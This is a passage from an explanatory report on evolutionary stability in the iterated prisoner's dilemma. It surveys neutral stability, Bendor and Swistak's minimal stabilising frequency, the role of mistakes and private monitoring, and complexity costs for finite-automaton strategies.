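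The tests Kuhn compares all require that no mutant B earn more against the resident A than A earns against itself. They differ in what else they require when B earns exactly as much against A as A does.

| Test | Requirement when B ties with A against A | Possible in a long iterated game? |
|---|---|---|
| Maynard Smith's ESS | A earns more against B than B does | No |
| Boyd and Lorberbaum's test | A earns at least as much as B against every strategy | No |
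| Neutral stability (NSS) | A earns at least as much against B as B does | Yes |

Any strategy that passes either Boyd and Lorberbaum's test or Maynard Smith's is neutrally stable, but neither test implies the other. ALLD at δ = 0.25 passes Boyd and Lorberbaum's test but fails Maynard Smith's. The random strategy in Maynard Smith's display contest is an ESS, so it passes his test, but it fails Boyd and Lorberbaum's because against an opponent who always gives up after a certain short time, an animal that persists slightly longer does better than one that draws its persistence time at random.

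The display contest also suggests that Boyd and Lorberbaum's test can be too demanding as a general standard. An animal with a fixed persistence time may gain a little from the presence of a third type, but as it becomes more common it meets its own kind more often and does badly, which limits its spread. A resident that failed the test there would lose only a little. The iterated prisoner's dilemma has no such limit, because neutral mutants do as well against each other as the residents do. If a steady supply of STFT gives TF2T an advantage, TF2T keeps that advantage as it becomes more common.

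The tests also differ in their assumptions about how strategies spread. According to Kuhn, a strategy that passes Boyd and Lorberbaum's test survives any sufficiently small invasion, even by several kinds of mutant, under any rule of evolution. Neutral stability guarantees survival under the replicator dynamics. Under those dynamics, TFT survives a single small invasion by TF2T and STFT because STFT disappears before TF2T has gained much. But if all players switch to whichever strategy scored highest, TF2T can take over at once, since even an advantage of 0.011 puts it first. Continual mutation or a less gradual rule of imitation can therefore remove a resident strategy that would survive one small invasion.

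The set of possible mutants matters just as much. If TFT and ALLD were the only strategies, both would be evolutionarily stable at δ = 0.75, because neither would have a neutral mutant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there may be good reason to exclude some strategies. For example, players who know nothing of earlier rounds can only use unconditional strategies, and among these, defection passes the strict test. In 2002, Lorberbaum and colleagues observed in *Are there really no evolutionarily stable strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* that the negative results make it hard to predict which strategies can remain common for long.

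### The dispute over Marinoff's proof

Marinoff (1990) gave a philosophical version of the argument in *The inapplicability of evolutionarily stable strategy to the prisoner's dilemma*, published in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*. Marinoff held that applying Maynard Smith's concept to the game produced a conflict between what the theory prescribed and what happened in practice, and resolved it by proving that the prisoner's dilemma has no ESS. The theory therefore prescribed nothing that practice could conflict with.

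A critic replied that the proof was flawed and that Marinoff had given no good reason to believe in the conflict. Even if the critic was right on both counts, the iterated game still has no ESS, because the neutral-mutant argument does not depend on Marinoff's proof. The reply is more damaging to the idea that observed behaviour had contradicted the theory, since TFT's success in Axelrod's tournaments is compatible with his theorem whether or not TFT counts as evolutionarily stable.

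## The reply that a weaker kind of stability is enough

Jonathan Bendor of Stanford University and Piotr Swistak of the University of Maryland accepted these proofs but did not think they counted against tit for tat. In papers published from 1995 onwards, they argued that the tests are too hard to pass. No repeated game has an ESS, and Boyd and Lorberbaum's test is hardly easier. In *The Evolution of Norms*, Bendor and Swistak (2001) recall their 1998 theorem that, in every nontrivial game with a long enough future, no pure strategy that responds only to how its current partner has treated it can pass it. A game is trivial, in their sense, if one move earns the highest payoff in the game whatever the other player does.

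If every strategy in practically every game fails a test, we learn nothing specific about TFT, or about cooperation, when TFT fails it too. A resident strategy in a repeated game can at most stop mutants from spreading. Bendor and Swistak therefore wanted to know which strategies keep their share of the population after a small invasion, and how large an invasion has to be before they lose it.

### Holding out against a mixed group

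Bendor and Swistak use neutral stability as the condition for a strategy to survive a small invasion, and Kuhn lists it under their names. The condition compares the resident strategy with one mutant at a time.

However, a strategy that can resist each of several mutants separately may not resist them when they arrive together. *Conventions in Repeated Games with Endogenous Separation* (Izquierdo and Izquierdo, 2025) gives a small example with three strategies. The second earns 2 against the third, the third earns 3 against the second, and every other payoff is 1. If only one of these two enters a population playing the first strategy, everyone earns 1 and the mutant has no advantage. If both enter, each earns more than 1 when it meets the other, so both do better on average than the first strategy, which declines.

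The remedy is to include mutants that choose their strategy at random. Suppose that 70 per cent of the invaders play B and 30 per cent play C. Their average payoff is the same as that of a single kind of mutant that chooses B with probability 0.7 and C with probability 0.3 before each game. Under the replicator dynamics, the resident's share rises if residents earn more than the invaders' average and falls if they earn less, so for a given average, differences in payoff among the invaders do not affect it. A resident therefore holds its share against every sufficiently small mixed group if and only if it meets the condition against every mutant, including those that choose at random.

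In Boyd and Lorberbaum's example, TFT's share can grow even though TF2T earns more. Suppose the population is 93 per cent TFT, 5 per cent TF2T and 2 per cent STFT, with δ = 0.75. TF2T earns 2.985 and TFT earns 2.974, so TF2T is ahead, as they said. But STFT earns only 2.31, which pulls the population average down to 2.96. TFT earns more than that average, so its share grows. TF2T grows proportionally faster, and both gain at the expense of STFT.

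### A folk theorem for neutral stability

Kuhn notes that at every level of cooperation from 0 to 100 per cent, some strategies satisfy the weaker condition. The level is the long-run share of rounds in which residents cooperate with each other.

The construction generalises ALT, which alternates until someone breaks the pattern. It replaces the alternation with an endless sequence of moves that has any desired proportion of cooperation. If δ is high enough, the resulting strategy is neutrally stable for the same reason as ALT. With the running payoffs, a strategy that cooperates in one round in ten is neutrally stable once δ is above about 0.90. The strategy with no cooperation is ALLD, which is neutrally stable at any δ.

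So TFT is stable under this condition, but almost every other strategy is too. Bendor and Swistak tell the strategies apart by the size of the invasion each can withstand.

### The minimal stabilising frequency

*The Evolutionary Stability of Cooperation* (Bendor and Swistak, 1997) compares strategies by their minimal stabilising frequency. This is the lowest share of the population above which a resident strategy does not lose ground under the replicator dynamics to any group of invaders, whatever their kinds and proportions. This standard is much stricter than the barrier against one particular mutant. TFT can resist ALLD with just over a sixth of the population, but ALLD is a fairly weak invader because its players do badly against each other.

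A cleverer mutant recognises its own kind. At some point it makes a move that residents never make, cooperates from then on with anyone who made the same move, and defects against everybody else. When δ is close to 1, the cost of this signal is negligible. The mutants then earn R among themselves, which is as much as residents could possibly earn among themselves. When a mutant meets a resident, constant defection gives the mutant at least P and the resident at most P. If p is the residents' share, then in the limit

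resident: at most pR + (1 − p)P

mutant: at least pP + (1 − p)R

The mutants do better whenever p is below one half, so no strategy can have a minimal stabilising frequency below one half when the future is long.

TFT can come arbitrarily close to that bound. Its players earn R with each other. Invaders cannot average more than R among themselves, because R is at least the average of T and S. TFT retaliates against each defection in the next round, so it and its opponent earn almost the same score, v, which is at most R. Residents then earn pR + (1 − p)v and invaders earn at most pv + (1 − p)R, so residents do at least as well once p reaches one half. The argument uses only two properties of TFT, that it never defects first and that it always retaliates at once, so it also applies to GRIM and to a majority made up of several such strategies.

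Retaliation is essential here. TF2T never defects first either, but a mutant that defects in every other round never triggers its punishment. The mutant earns 4 and 3 in alternate rounds, more than the residents' 3 per round, so TF2T has no stabilising frequency.

At δ = 0.75 the signal is no longer cheap. A mutant that defects in round one to identify itself earns 2.5 with its own kind. If it goes on defecting against TFT, it earns 1.75 and TFT earns 0.75. The two strategies are level when

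3p + 0.75(1 − p) = 1.75p + 2.5(1 − p)

which gives p = 7/12, or about 58 per cent. TFT needs at least this much. Some mixtures of mutants signal a little more cheaply, so the true figure is higher, but one can put a ceiling on it. With the running payoffs, each defection gains the defector 1 and costs the opponent 3. Suppose that invaders defect against TFT in a share d of rounds, weighted by δ. TFT retaliates one round later, hence in a share 0.75d. The invaders earn 3 + d − 2.25d = 3 − 1.25d from these games and TFT earns 3 − 3d + 0.75d = 3 − 2.25d. Even if the invaders average a full 3 among themselves, TFT stays ahead provided that 1.25p is at least 2.25(1 − p), which holds from p = 9/14, or 64 per cent. At δ = 0.99, the same two calculations put TFT's requirement between 50.3 and 50.5 per cent.

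ALLD does far worse. At δ = 0.75, TFT can grow in a population of defectors once its share reaches one sixth, so ALLD needs a share of at least five sixths to resist it. At δ = 0.99, TFT can grow from a share of about 0.5%.

Strategies that cooperate only part of the time fall in between, for two reasons. If residents earn little with each other, a mutant loses little by breaking their pattern. Mutants can also outdo the residents by cooperating fully among themselves, an advantage they would not have against fully cooperative residents. For strategies that punish any departure with permanent defection, the required share approaches 1 − x/2 as δ approaches 1, where x is the residents' payoff expressed as a fraction of the distance from P to R.

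| Resident | Payoff against itself as δ approaches 1 | Share it needs |
|---|---|---|
| TFT | 3 | 50% |
| ALT | 2 | 75% |
| WSLS | 3 | 83% |
| ALLD | 1 | 100% |

Bendor and Swistak conclude that part of Axelrod's account is false but that his main intuition was right in one sense, because retaliatory, conditionally cooperative strategies need the smallest majority to be stable. The equilibria they support are therefore the easiest to reach and to keep. The result also covers other games, including chicken and the stag hunt.

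### What the ranking leaves out

WSLS cooperates fully with itself, yet it needs a larger majority to be stable than the wasteful ALT does. This is because it is lenient towards constant defectors, who average 2.5 against it in a long game and leave it with 0.5. Despite ranking below ALT, WSLS is among the most successful strategies in many evolutionary simulations. The discrepancy may arise partly because the minimal stabilising frequency measures resistance to the worst conceivable invaders arriving in large numbers, while simulated populations mostly face a few mutants at a time.

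Mistakes probably matter more. In all these calculations, players always make the moves they intend, so two TFT players never have a reason to retaliate. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* notes that when players move simultaneously and errors are possible but rare, WSLS is evolutionarily stable if the benefit of receiving cooperation is large enough relative to its cost. The low ranking of WSLS in calculations without errors is therefore a poor guide to how it does when errors occur.

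Another problem is that the guarantee covers only a single invasion, and the next one starts with whatever neutral mutants the last left behind. If 5 per cent of the population, drawn at random, switched to ALLC on each of nine occasions, TFT's share would fall from 100 to 63 per cent, just below the ceiling calculated above. After sixteen occasions it would be 44 per cent, and plain ALLD could spread. These small invasions do no harm if the newcomers retaliate, as GRIM does, because they then belong to the same protective majority. But while everyone cooperates, selection cannot favour newcomers who retaliate over those who don't.

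So a minimal stabilising frequency of one half is good evidence that TFT can survive a large shock, but much weaker evidence that it will survive a long run of small ones.

### Stability under any rule of imitation

The ranking also depends on the replicator dynamics. If everyone copies the top scorer instead, TFT loses its protection against TF2T. Bendor and Swistak reasoned that people adjust their behaviour in different ways and that nobody is likely to discover the exact rule, so in their 2001 paper they looked for strategies that are stable under every rule by which more successful strategies grow faster. By their own theorem, no pure strategy that responds only to how its partner treats it can be stable under all these rules when the future is long. They therefore let players see what their partners do to others.

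A rule for punishing free riders has to cover failures to punish at every level. Suppose that GRIM players also defect against anyone who, like TF2T, tolerates an opening defection by STFT. Ordinary GRIM then becomes the free rider. It punishes STFT but keeps cooperating with TF2T, so it outscores the stricter resident. If the resident also punishes ordinary GRIM for this, a mutant that does everything except punish ordinary GRIM can invade, and so on without end.

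Bendor and Swistak found a simple rule that does this, which they call conformity. A conformist cooperates with friends and defects against foes. Everyone starts as a friend, and a player who breaks this rule even once becomes a foe for good. Any mutant that behaves differently from the residents towards anybody soon faces permanent defection from all of them, so if δ is high enough it earns less than they do. In other versions, offenders become friends again if they cooperate through enough rounds of punishment to cancel their gains.

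Conformity requires a somewhat larger majority than TFT does under the replicator dynamics. Where people imitate only the top scorer, a few mutants can do very well by exploiting accomplices who cooperate with them at every turn, and the accomplices' poor results no longer count against the invasion. A top scorer of this kind earns P from residents and T from accomplices. Setting pR + (1 − p)P equal to pP + (1 − p)T gives

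p = (T − P)/(T + R − 2P)

as δ approaches 1. This is 60 per cent with the running payoffs, and two thirds with Axelrod's.

ALLC is still a neutral mutant of conformity, so conformity is not an ESS either. But a conformist, unlike a TFT player, treats an ALLC player as a foe as soon as that player cooperates with a defector. As long as defectors turn up now and then, ALLC cannot spread unnoticed. Bendor and Swistak concede that ALLC could still take over if it drifted to a majority before any defector arrived, though they think this unlikely because drift is slow.

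The folk theorem holds here with one exception. Any positive level of cooperation can be stable under all rules of imitation, but complete defection cannot, because residents who already defect against everyone have no further way to punish a free rider. ALLD is, by contrast, neutrally stable. But conformity depends on information about what happens between other players, which players in the standard iterated game do not have. If this information is very scarce, they cannot tell friends from foes, and Bendor and Swistak suspect that this kind of enforcement becomes fragile in large or error-prone communities.

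### When partners can leave

Izquierdo and Izquierdo study a model in which players can leave their partners, unlike in the models so far. After each round, either partner may leave and join a pool of single players, who pair up at random and know nothing of one another's past. Partnerships also break up by chance, so δ is still the probability that a pair continues if both want to stay.

There is still no ESS, but strategies can still be neutrally stable, as long as neutral stability is defined carefully. Payoffs are no longer simple weighted averages over the population, because strategies that often leave are more common among single players than in the population as a whole. The definition that Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara proposed in 2009 considers only one kind of mutant at a time. Izquierdo and Izquierdo give a three-strategy example in which the first strategy satisfies that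 definition but still declines under the replicator dynamics. Their definition covers mixed groups of mutants, and they prove that a population that meets it stays close to its original state after any small disturbance.

In this setting, no strategy at the top of Bendor and Swistak's ranking that opens with cooperation is even a Nash equilibrium. Against TFT, a player can defect in the first round, collect 4, and leave before TFT retaliates. By doing the same to each new partner, the player averages 4, while the residents average 3.

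Cooperation has to begin with a period of low payoffs that makes new partnerships unattractive. Suppose that residents defect in the first round with every new partner, cooperate from the second round on, and leave anyone who departs from this pattern. At δ = 0.75 they average 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 3 = 2.5. A mutant that defects in both of the first two rounds and then leaves earns 1, 4, 1, 4 and so on, which averages 2.29. Waiting longer to defect also earns less than 2.5, so the strategy is neutrally stable. The residents all give up a sixth of the payoff from full cooperation, because they cannot tell an honest newcomer from one who has just cheated someone else.

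Izquierdo and Izquierdo prove a folk theorem for these games too. In the prisoner's dilemma, if δ is close enough to 1, neutrally stable strategies can give residents a payoff arbitrarily close to any value between P and R. In the example above, one round of mutual defection is still enough of a deterrent as δ rises. That round becomes a shrinking share of a partnership, so the residents' payoff approaches 3. Residents who follow a neutrally stable strategy in this game never leave each other by choice. If they did, a mutant that stayed and cooperated with its own kind could do better than them.

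## The view that mistakes make some strategies stable

Every proof that the iterated game has no ESS allows for players who never make a mistake. The neutral mutants of a deterministic strategy depend on this, because they differ from it only in instructions that are never used. If instead each intended move has the same small chance e of coming out as the opposite move, whether a mutant or a resident makes it, then any history can occur, whichever strategies meet. A mutant's altered instruction is therefore sometimes used, and then affects the mutant's payoff.

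Reinhard Selten introduced mistakes of this kind into game theory in 1975. His "trembling hand" test keeps a Nash equilibrium only if it is the limit of equilibria in games where players make rarer and rarer mistakes (Geritz 2013, *Evolution and the Theory of Games*). The test rules out some equilibria, but Robert Boyd showed that mistakes can also give the iterated game an ESS, provided that they never disappear entirely.

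### A best reply after every history

In *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, Boyd requires a strategy to be a "strong perfect equilibrium" against itself. After every possible sequence of moves, including those that only a mistake could produce, following the strategy must be the single best reply to an opponent who also follows it. Any mutant strategy B must differ from the resident strategy A after some history. Mistakes ensure that this history sometimes occurs, and B then does worse than A would, so V(A, A) > V(B, A) for every different B. A therefore passes Maynard Smith's test on the first comparison, without any ties.

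ALLD meets the condition at any δ. A defector cooperates only by accident, and the other player can't make those accidents more likely. With the running payoffs, cooperating against a defector lowers a player's payoff by 1 immediately and gains nothing later. STFT is a neutral mutant of ALLD in the game without mistakes, but mistakes put it at a disadvantage because it responds to each accidental cooperation by deliberately cooperating. If one move in a hundred goes wrong and δ = 0.75, STFT earns 1.013 against ALLD, while ALLD earns 1.020 against itself.

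This difference is small and shrinks in proportion to the mistake rate. But the share that STFT needs before it can spread barely changes. It is 18 per cent when e = 0.01 and approaches one sixth as e approaches 0. STFT's losses against defectors and its gains with other STFT players both come only after mistakes, so rarer mistakes reduce them equally. Rare mistakes are therefore enough to make ALLD an ESS in an infinitely large population, but selection against mutants that would be neutral without mistakes is very weak, and chance could easily outweigh it in a finite population.

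For WSLS there are two situations to check. If the players have just made the same move, both are about to cooperate. A player who defects instead earns T, both players then defect and earn P, and cooperation resumes. Over those two rounds the player gets T + δP instead of R + δR, so cooperating is better if

δ > (T − R)/(R − P)

If the players have just made different moves, both are about to defect. A player who cooperates instead earns S rather than P and delays the return to cooperation by a round, which always lowers that player's total payoff. WSLS is therefore an ESS when δ exceeds the fraction above and mistakes are rare enough. The fraction is 1/2 with the running payoffs. With Axelrod's payoffs it is 1, which δ never reaches. A single round of punishment is too mild to deter defection when T is 5.

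A longer punishment solves this problem. *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (Dal Bó and Pujals, 2020) describes a family of trigger strategies that respond to any departure with n rounds of defection and then cooperate again. With two rounds of punishment and Axelrod's payoffs, cooperation is the better choice if 2δ + 2δ² > 2, which holds when δ is above about 0.62.

In the running example, mistakes stop TFT from being a Nash equilibrium. Suppose one of two TFT players defects by accident. If the other retaliates, they begin to take turns defecting, which gives the retaliator 2.29 at δ = 0.75. Ignoring the defection would restore full cooperation and give 3. In general, retaliation is a best reply only if δ is at most (T − R)/(R − S), but without mistakes TFT is a Nash equilibrium only if δ is at least this large.

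Boyd found that a modified TFT, now known as contrite tit for tat, does meet the condition. A player who has defected by accident accepts one retaliation without defecting in return, and both then cooperate again. At δ = 0.75, the offender earns 2.25 by accepting the punishment immediately and 1.94 by defecting once more before accepting it.

### Players who are never perfectly reliable

Lorberbaum and colleagues extended this approach to strategies that choose their moves at random. In *Are there really no evolutionarily stable strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*, they argue that the negative result may be a "mathematical technicality" that depends on implausibly perfect players. In their model, a player cooperates with a probability between e and 1 − e after every history, where e is a fixed number between 0 and 1/2. A strategy that always uses one of these two limits is equivalent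 to a pure strategy whose player makes mistakes at rate e.

Lorberbaum and colleagues prove that an ESS must use one of the limits after every history. Players who randomise at a Nash equilibrium must be indifferent between the two moves, which again lets mutants do as well as residents. When e is small enough, exactly three memory-one strategies are evolutionarily stable: noisy versions of WSLS, ALLD and Grudge, which cooperates only if both players cooperated in the last round. Grudge behaves like GRIM, except that two simultaneous accidents can restore cooperation.

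According to *n-Move Memory Evolutionarily Stable Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Clemens, 2013), the stability of two of the three strategies depends on the payoffs. In a very long game, WSLS is stable if 2R > T + P, the limit of the condition on δ as δ approaches 1. Grudge is stable only if R + 2S < 3P. One accident ends cooperation between two Grudge players, but only two simultaneous accidents restore it, so they defect for nearly all of a long game and earn about P per round. When ALLC plays Grudge, a single accident by the Grudge player restores cooperation. Both players then cooperate in about a third of all rounds, which gives the ALLC player an average of (R + 2S)/3. This equals P with both the running payoffs and Axelrod's, so the comparison depends on smaller effects of the mistakes.

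David Housman, who reviewed Clemens's report, became fairly convinced that the proof by Lorberbaum and colleagues was wrong. The list is still correct in the running example. Ignoring the opening move, there are sixteen deterministic memory-one strategies, and only ALLD, Grudge and WSLS satisfy Boyd's condition at δ = 0.75 with very rare mistakes.

### A signal after the pattern breaks

Mistakes make an ESS possible again but do little to narrow the range of equilibria. At δ = 0.75, ALT also meets Boyd's condition. A player who keeps to the alternating pattern can expect at least 1.86 from any point in it, while one who breaks it gets at most 1.75. After a break, both players defect forever, and defecting is then the best reply, as it is against ALLD. ALT is therefore an ESS if mistakes are rare enough, even though it is wasteful.

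Fudenberg and Maskin (1990), in *Evolution and Cooperation in Noisy Repeated Games*, reached the much stronger conclusion that only strategies with almost full cooperation are stable when players are very patient and mistakes are very rare. Maskin illustrates the argument with ALT and the payoffs R = 2, T = 3, S = −1 and P = 0. These are the payoffs used elsewhere in this report minus 1, so comparisons between strategies don't change. Players care about their average payoff over an endless game, and two ALT players average 1 each per round as long as the pattern lasts.

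Sooner or later, one of two ALT players makes a wrong move, and both earn 0 from then on. A mutant could behave like ALT until the pattern breaks and then cooperate once as a signal. If the other player cooperates in the same round, the mutant cooperates from then on. Otherwise it defects forever. Against ALT, the signal lowers the mutant's payoff by 1 in a single round, which doesn't change its average over infinitely many rounds, so after a break both strategies earn 0 against ALT. But two mutants earn almost 2 each after a break, while ALT earns 0 against a mutant. The mutant therefore does as well as ALT against ALT players and better against other mutants, so it can invade however rare it is.

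Without mistakes this mutant would be neutral, because the pattern would never break and nobody would need to signal. In Boyd's theory, mistakes let selection remove mutants that would otherwise be neutral, whereas in Fudenberg and Maskin's they let some of these mutants do better than the residents.

The general proof uses the worst situation that can arise between two residents. Bernergård (2010), in a summary also titled *Evolution and Cooperation in Noisy Repeated Games*, explains that the theorem covers only strategies of finite complexity, which he takes to mean finite automata. Such a strategy has a history after which its players do worst. If their payoff from then on is inefficient, a mutant can signal there and cooperate fully with anyone who signals back. The residents cannot punish the signal, because they are already in their worst situation. So a stable strategy must be efficient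 even after its worst history, and therefore also from the start.

In the prisoner's dilemma, this means players must return to full cooperation after any mistake. ALLD, GRIM and ALT fail because they can lead to permanent defection, and TFT fails because a single mistake leads to alternating defections. WSLS cooperates again after only one round of mutual defection, and Maskin reports that it is stable with these payoffs. The 1990 paper treats mistakes and impatience as infinitesimal. A later manuscript by the same two authors, which Maskin dates to 2007 and Dal Bó and Pujals date to 1993, covers small positive values of both.

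The argument depends on punishment being wasteful. Maskin also describes a game in which both players normally earn 2, but a player who departs from the agreed move earns 1 from then on while the other earns 4. Their combined earnings rise from 4 to 5 during the punishment, and no other outcome has a higher total. A mutant therefore has nothing to gain by proposing an end to the punishment, so the inefficient agreement is stable. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is worse for both players than mutual cooperation, so a mutant can always improve on a permanent punishment.

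### Why ALLD passes Boyd's test but not Fudenberg and Maskin's

ALLD and ALT pass Boyd's test but fail Fudenberg and Maskin's, even though Boyd requires strict inequalities and Fudenberg and Maskin use only the weak one that defines neutral stability. This happens because the two theories treat patience differently.

For any δ below 1, the signal has a real cost. In Maskin's payoffs, a mutant that signals to an ALT player after a break loses 1 in that round, which carries weight 1 − δ. If mutants make up a share x of the population, they earn 2x − (1 − δ)(1 − x) after a break, and ALT players earn 3(1 − δ)x. The mutants do better if

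x > (1 − δ)/(2δ)

The mistake rate does not appear in this formula because a break is equally likely for both strategies, so its probability scales the mutants' gains and losses by the same factor. How often the residents cooperated before the break does not matter either. GRIM mutants among ALLD players signal in the first round instead of after a mistake, but they need the same share of the population when mistakes are very rare.

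| δ | Expected rounds | Share the mutants need |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 4 | 16.7% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.6% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.5% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.05% |

Boyd's test holds δ fixed and allows mutants to be arbitrarily rare. ALLD passes because the share of mutants needed to invade is always above zero. Heller (2015), in *Instability of Equilibria with Private Monitoring*, gives a bound that covers every possible mutant. With the running payoffs, defectors can repel any invasion of up to (1 − δ)/2 of the population, or 12.5 per cent at δ = 0.75, but this bound also vanishes as δ approaches 1. In Fudenberg and Maskin's 1990 model, signalling does not lower the mutant's payoff, so the first comparison is a tie and the second favours the mutant. For finite patience, according to Dal Bó and Pujals, Fudenberg and Maskin require a stable strategy to repel invasions up to a size that does not shrink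 as players become more patient.

It also matters whether mistakes become rare before or after players become patient. Suppose two GRIM players each make a mistake in one move in a hundred. At δ = 0.75, about 94 per cent of the total weight falls on rounds up to and including the first mistake, so they mostly cooperate. At δ = 0.999, the figure is about 5 per cent, so they mostly defect. GRIM therefore looks efficient if mistakes vanish first, but almost as bad as ALLD if players become perfectly patient first.

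Dal Bó and Pujals deal with this by requiring mistakes to become rare fast enough as δ approaches 1. They then look for strategies that can repel invasions of some fixed size by any finite mixture of mutants, without limiting the complexity of the strategies. A strategy fails this test if it defects forever after any history, even one that only a mistake could produce. GRIM therefore fails, although GRIM players cooperate with each other as long as nobody makes a mistake. Without mistakes, GRIM needed only half the population to resist invasion when the future was long, but with rare mistakes the share it needs approaches 100 per cent as δ approaches 1.

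WSLS passes if 2R > T + P. In any prisoner's dilemma, a trigger strategy with a long enough but finite punishment also passes. Dal Bó and Pujals prove that a symmetric strategy, meaning one that responds to what happened without regard to who did it, passes only if it leads back to full cooperation after every history. For other strategies, they give only a lower bound on payoffs. If one player exploits the other in at most a share c of rounds, two residents must earn at least R − c(T − S) from the start of the game. With the running payoffs and c = 0.1, this bound is 2.6. They leave open whether any inefficient strategy passes.

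So the prediction of cooperation comes from patience combined with mistakes. In short relationships, mistakes still leave many stable strategies. Dal Bó and Pujals note that Boyd, and later Kim in 1994, found this for a given level of patience and mistake rate. At δ = 0.75, the stable strategies include ALLD, ALT, GRIM, WSLS and contrite tit for tat. By the formula above, signalling mutants that make up 1 per cent of the population can displace defectors only if relationships last about 50 rounds on average.

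*Trembles may support cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma game* finds that mistakes can make some conditionally cooperative strategies stable, but only if the benefit of cooperation is neither too low nor too high relative to its cost. Under TFT, for example, a higher benefit makes it more tempting to let a defection go unpunished, because the player gains more from renewed cooperation.

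### When only one player notices the mistake

In the calculations so far, both players see the moves actually made, so they agree on the history even after an accident. If a player misperceives the other's move, the two remember different histories. Maskin (2010), in *Culture, Cooperation, and Repeated Games*, presents the ALT example with this kind of mistake and argues that the same mutant invades.

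However, the mutant as described can now do worse than ALT. Suppose it plays against an ALT player, both defect as the pattern requires, and the mutant wrongly sees the other player cooperate. The mutant treats this as a break in the pattern and cooperates in the next round as a signal. The ALT player has seen no break, but it also cooperates because the pattern calls for it. The mutant takes this as a reply and cooperates from then on, while the ALT player soon sees a real break and defects forever. The mutant then earns −1 per round, where an ALT player in its place would have earned 0. While the mutant is rare, nearly all of its opponents are ALT players, so it cannot invade. A more elaborate mutant might avoid this problem, but it would need a signal that works even when the two players disagree about whether the pattern has broken.

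Contrite tit for tat has a similar problem. It relies on both players knowing who defected first without cause. If one of them wrongly sees a defection and retaliates, the other regards the retaliation as unprovoked. Each considers their own defections justified, and they take turns defecting just as two TFT players would. Two WSLS players recover from the same mistake, cooperating again after one round of exploitation and one of mutual defection.

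Economists call this problem private monitoring, in which each player receives a private and imperfect signal of the other's move. A firm in a cartel, for example, sees its own sales but not its rivals' secret discounts. The usual approach is to look for belief-free equilibria, in which a player's strategy remains a best reply whatever the other player has seen, so neither has to guess what the other believes. *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria* (Heller, 2017) shows that only those that repeat an equilibrium of the one-shot game can be evolutionarily stable, which in the prisoner's dilemma means constant defection.

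The cooperative equilibria fail because they keep players indifferent between cooperating and defecting. One example with perfect information is the random strategy described earlier, against which every strategy earns 2. Against ALLD, it earns only 0.67, while another defector earns 1. Defectors therefore do as well as residents against residents and better than residents against defectors, so they can invade.

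Heller shows that these equilibria also fail a much milder test, in which an equilibrium fails only if a finite series of invasions can lead from it to an ESS. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutants that defect whenever defection is a best reply can replace the residents, and ALLD can then replace those mutants. The series ends there because ALLD is an ESS when every signal can occur after every move. Sugaya and Takahashi had already found that, in general, only belief-free equilibria survive small changes in how players observe each other. Heller suggests from these two results that defection is the only outcome robust to small changes in both observation and opponents' behaviour.

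Cooperation can still be evolutionarily stable if the players' signals are closely correlated, so that when one sees a defection the other usually knows it. If players can also tell each other what they have seen, cooperation can be at least neutrally stable. Heller left open whether any strategy could sustain stable cooperation when the signals are independent and players cannot communicate.

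## The view that the cost of complex strategies decides what is stable

Mistakes break the ties between a resident strategy and its neutral mutants by triggering instructions that would otherwise go unused. The ties also break if each instruction a strategy carries slightly lowers its payoff, even when unused, because a more complex strategy then earns less than a simpler one that behaves identically. Economists who explored this idea concluded, depending on their assumptions, that only full cooperation is stable, that only constant defection is, or that almost any level of cooperation is.

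### Counting states

The measure of complexity, the number of states in a finite automaton, comes from Rubinstein's *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1986). A finite automaton has a limited number of states, including a starting state. Each state specifies a move and which state follows each possible move by the opponent. ALLD and ALLC need one state. TFT, STFT, GRIM and WSLS need two, one for cooperating and one for defecting, and TF2T needs three. Rubinstein imagined that players pay a small fee for every state they maintain, however rarely they use it. He called the measure "fairly naive" because it ignores how complicated the rules for moving between states are.

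Restricting players to finite automata rules out few equilibrium payoffs, but adding a cost for each state makes a large difference. Let k be the cost per state, in the same units as the average payoff per round. In a population of defectors, ALLD earns 1 − k and STFT earns 1 − 2k, so STFT can no longer spread by neutral drift. In a population of TFT players, residents earn 3 − 2k and an ALLC mutant earns 3 − k. ALLC is therefore a better reply to TFT than TFT is, so TFT is not even a Nash equilibrium. GRIM and WSLS are not Nash equilibria either, because their players lose k for a punishment state that they never use with each other.

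A cooperative equilibrium can therefore have no spare states, so any state it uses for punishment must also occur when two residents meet. The simplest example is Tat for Tit, which is WSLS with an opening defection, as Binmore points out. Two Tat for Tit players defect in round one and cooperate from then on, which gives them a discounted average of 2.5 at δ = 0.75, before complexity costs. If one of them later defects, the other returns to its starting state and defects too. Against Tat for Tit, ALLD alternates between earning 1 and 4, for a discounted average of 2.29. ALLD uses one state fewer, so it is the better reply only if the cost per state, k, is above 0.21.

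With a positive cost per state, every cooperative equilibrium must open with defection. The residents' normal pattern has a point from which they can expect the least. Expected payoffs rise after a round of mutual defection, so if this worst point came later in the game, the round before it would have to be one of cooperation. A player who defected in that round would gain immediately, and the opponent could not respond with anything worse than what was coming anyway. The worst point must therefore be the first round, and players must defect in it, because cooperating would lead to something worse still. Like the waiting period in the game where partners can leave, the opening defection makes starting again unattractive.

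Rubinstein's own conclusion was less favourable to cooperation, because he let players discard states during the game. After round one, two Tat for Tit players no longer need their defecting state, so each has a reason to drop it, and then nothing deters defection. Rubinstein and Abreu (1988) instead studied players who choose an automaton once, before the game. Equilibria can then have average payoffs arbitrarily close to any value between P and R, so the cost of states eliminates many strategies but does not determine whether players cooperate or defect.

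### Full cooperation or constant defection

Binmore and Samuelson (1991), in *Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata*, modified Maynard Smith's test to narrow the choice. Their players care about the average payoff over an endless game. The modified test first compares the payoffs that the resident and the mutant get against the resident. If these are equal, it compares their payoffs against the mutant. If those are also equal, the resident must have no more states than the mutant.

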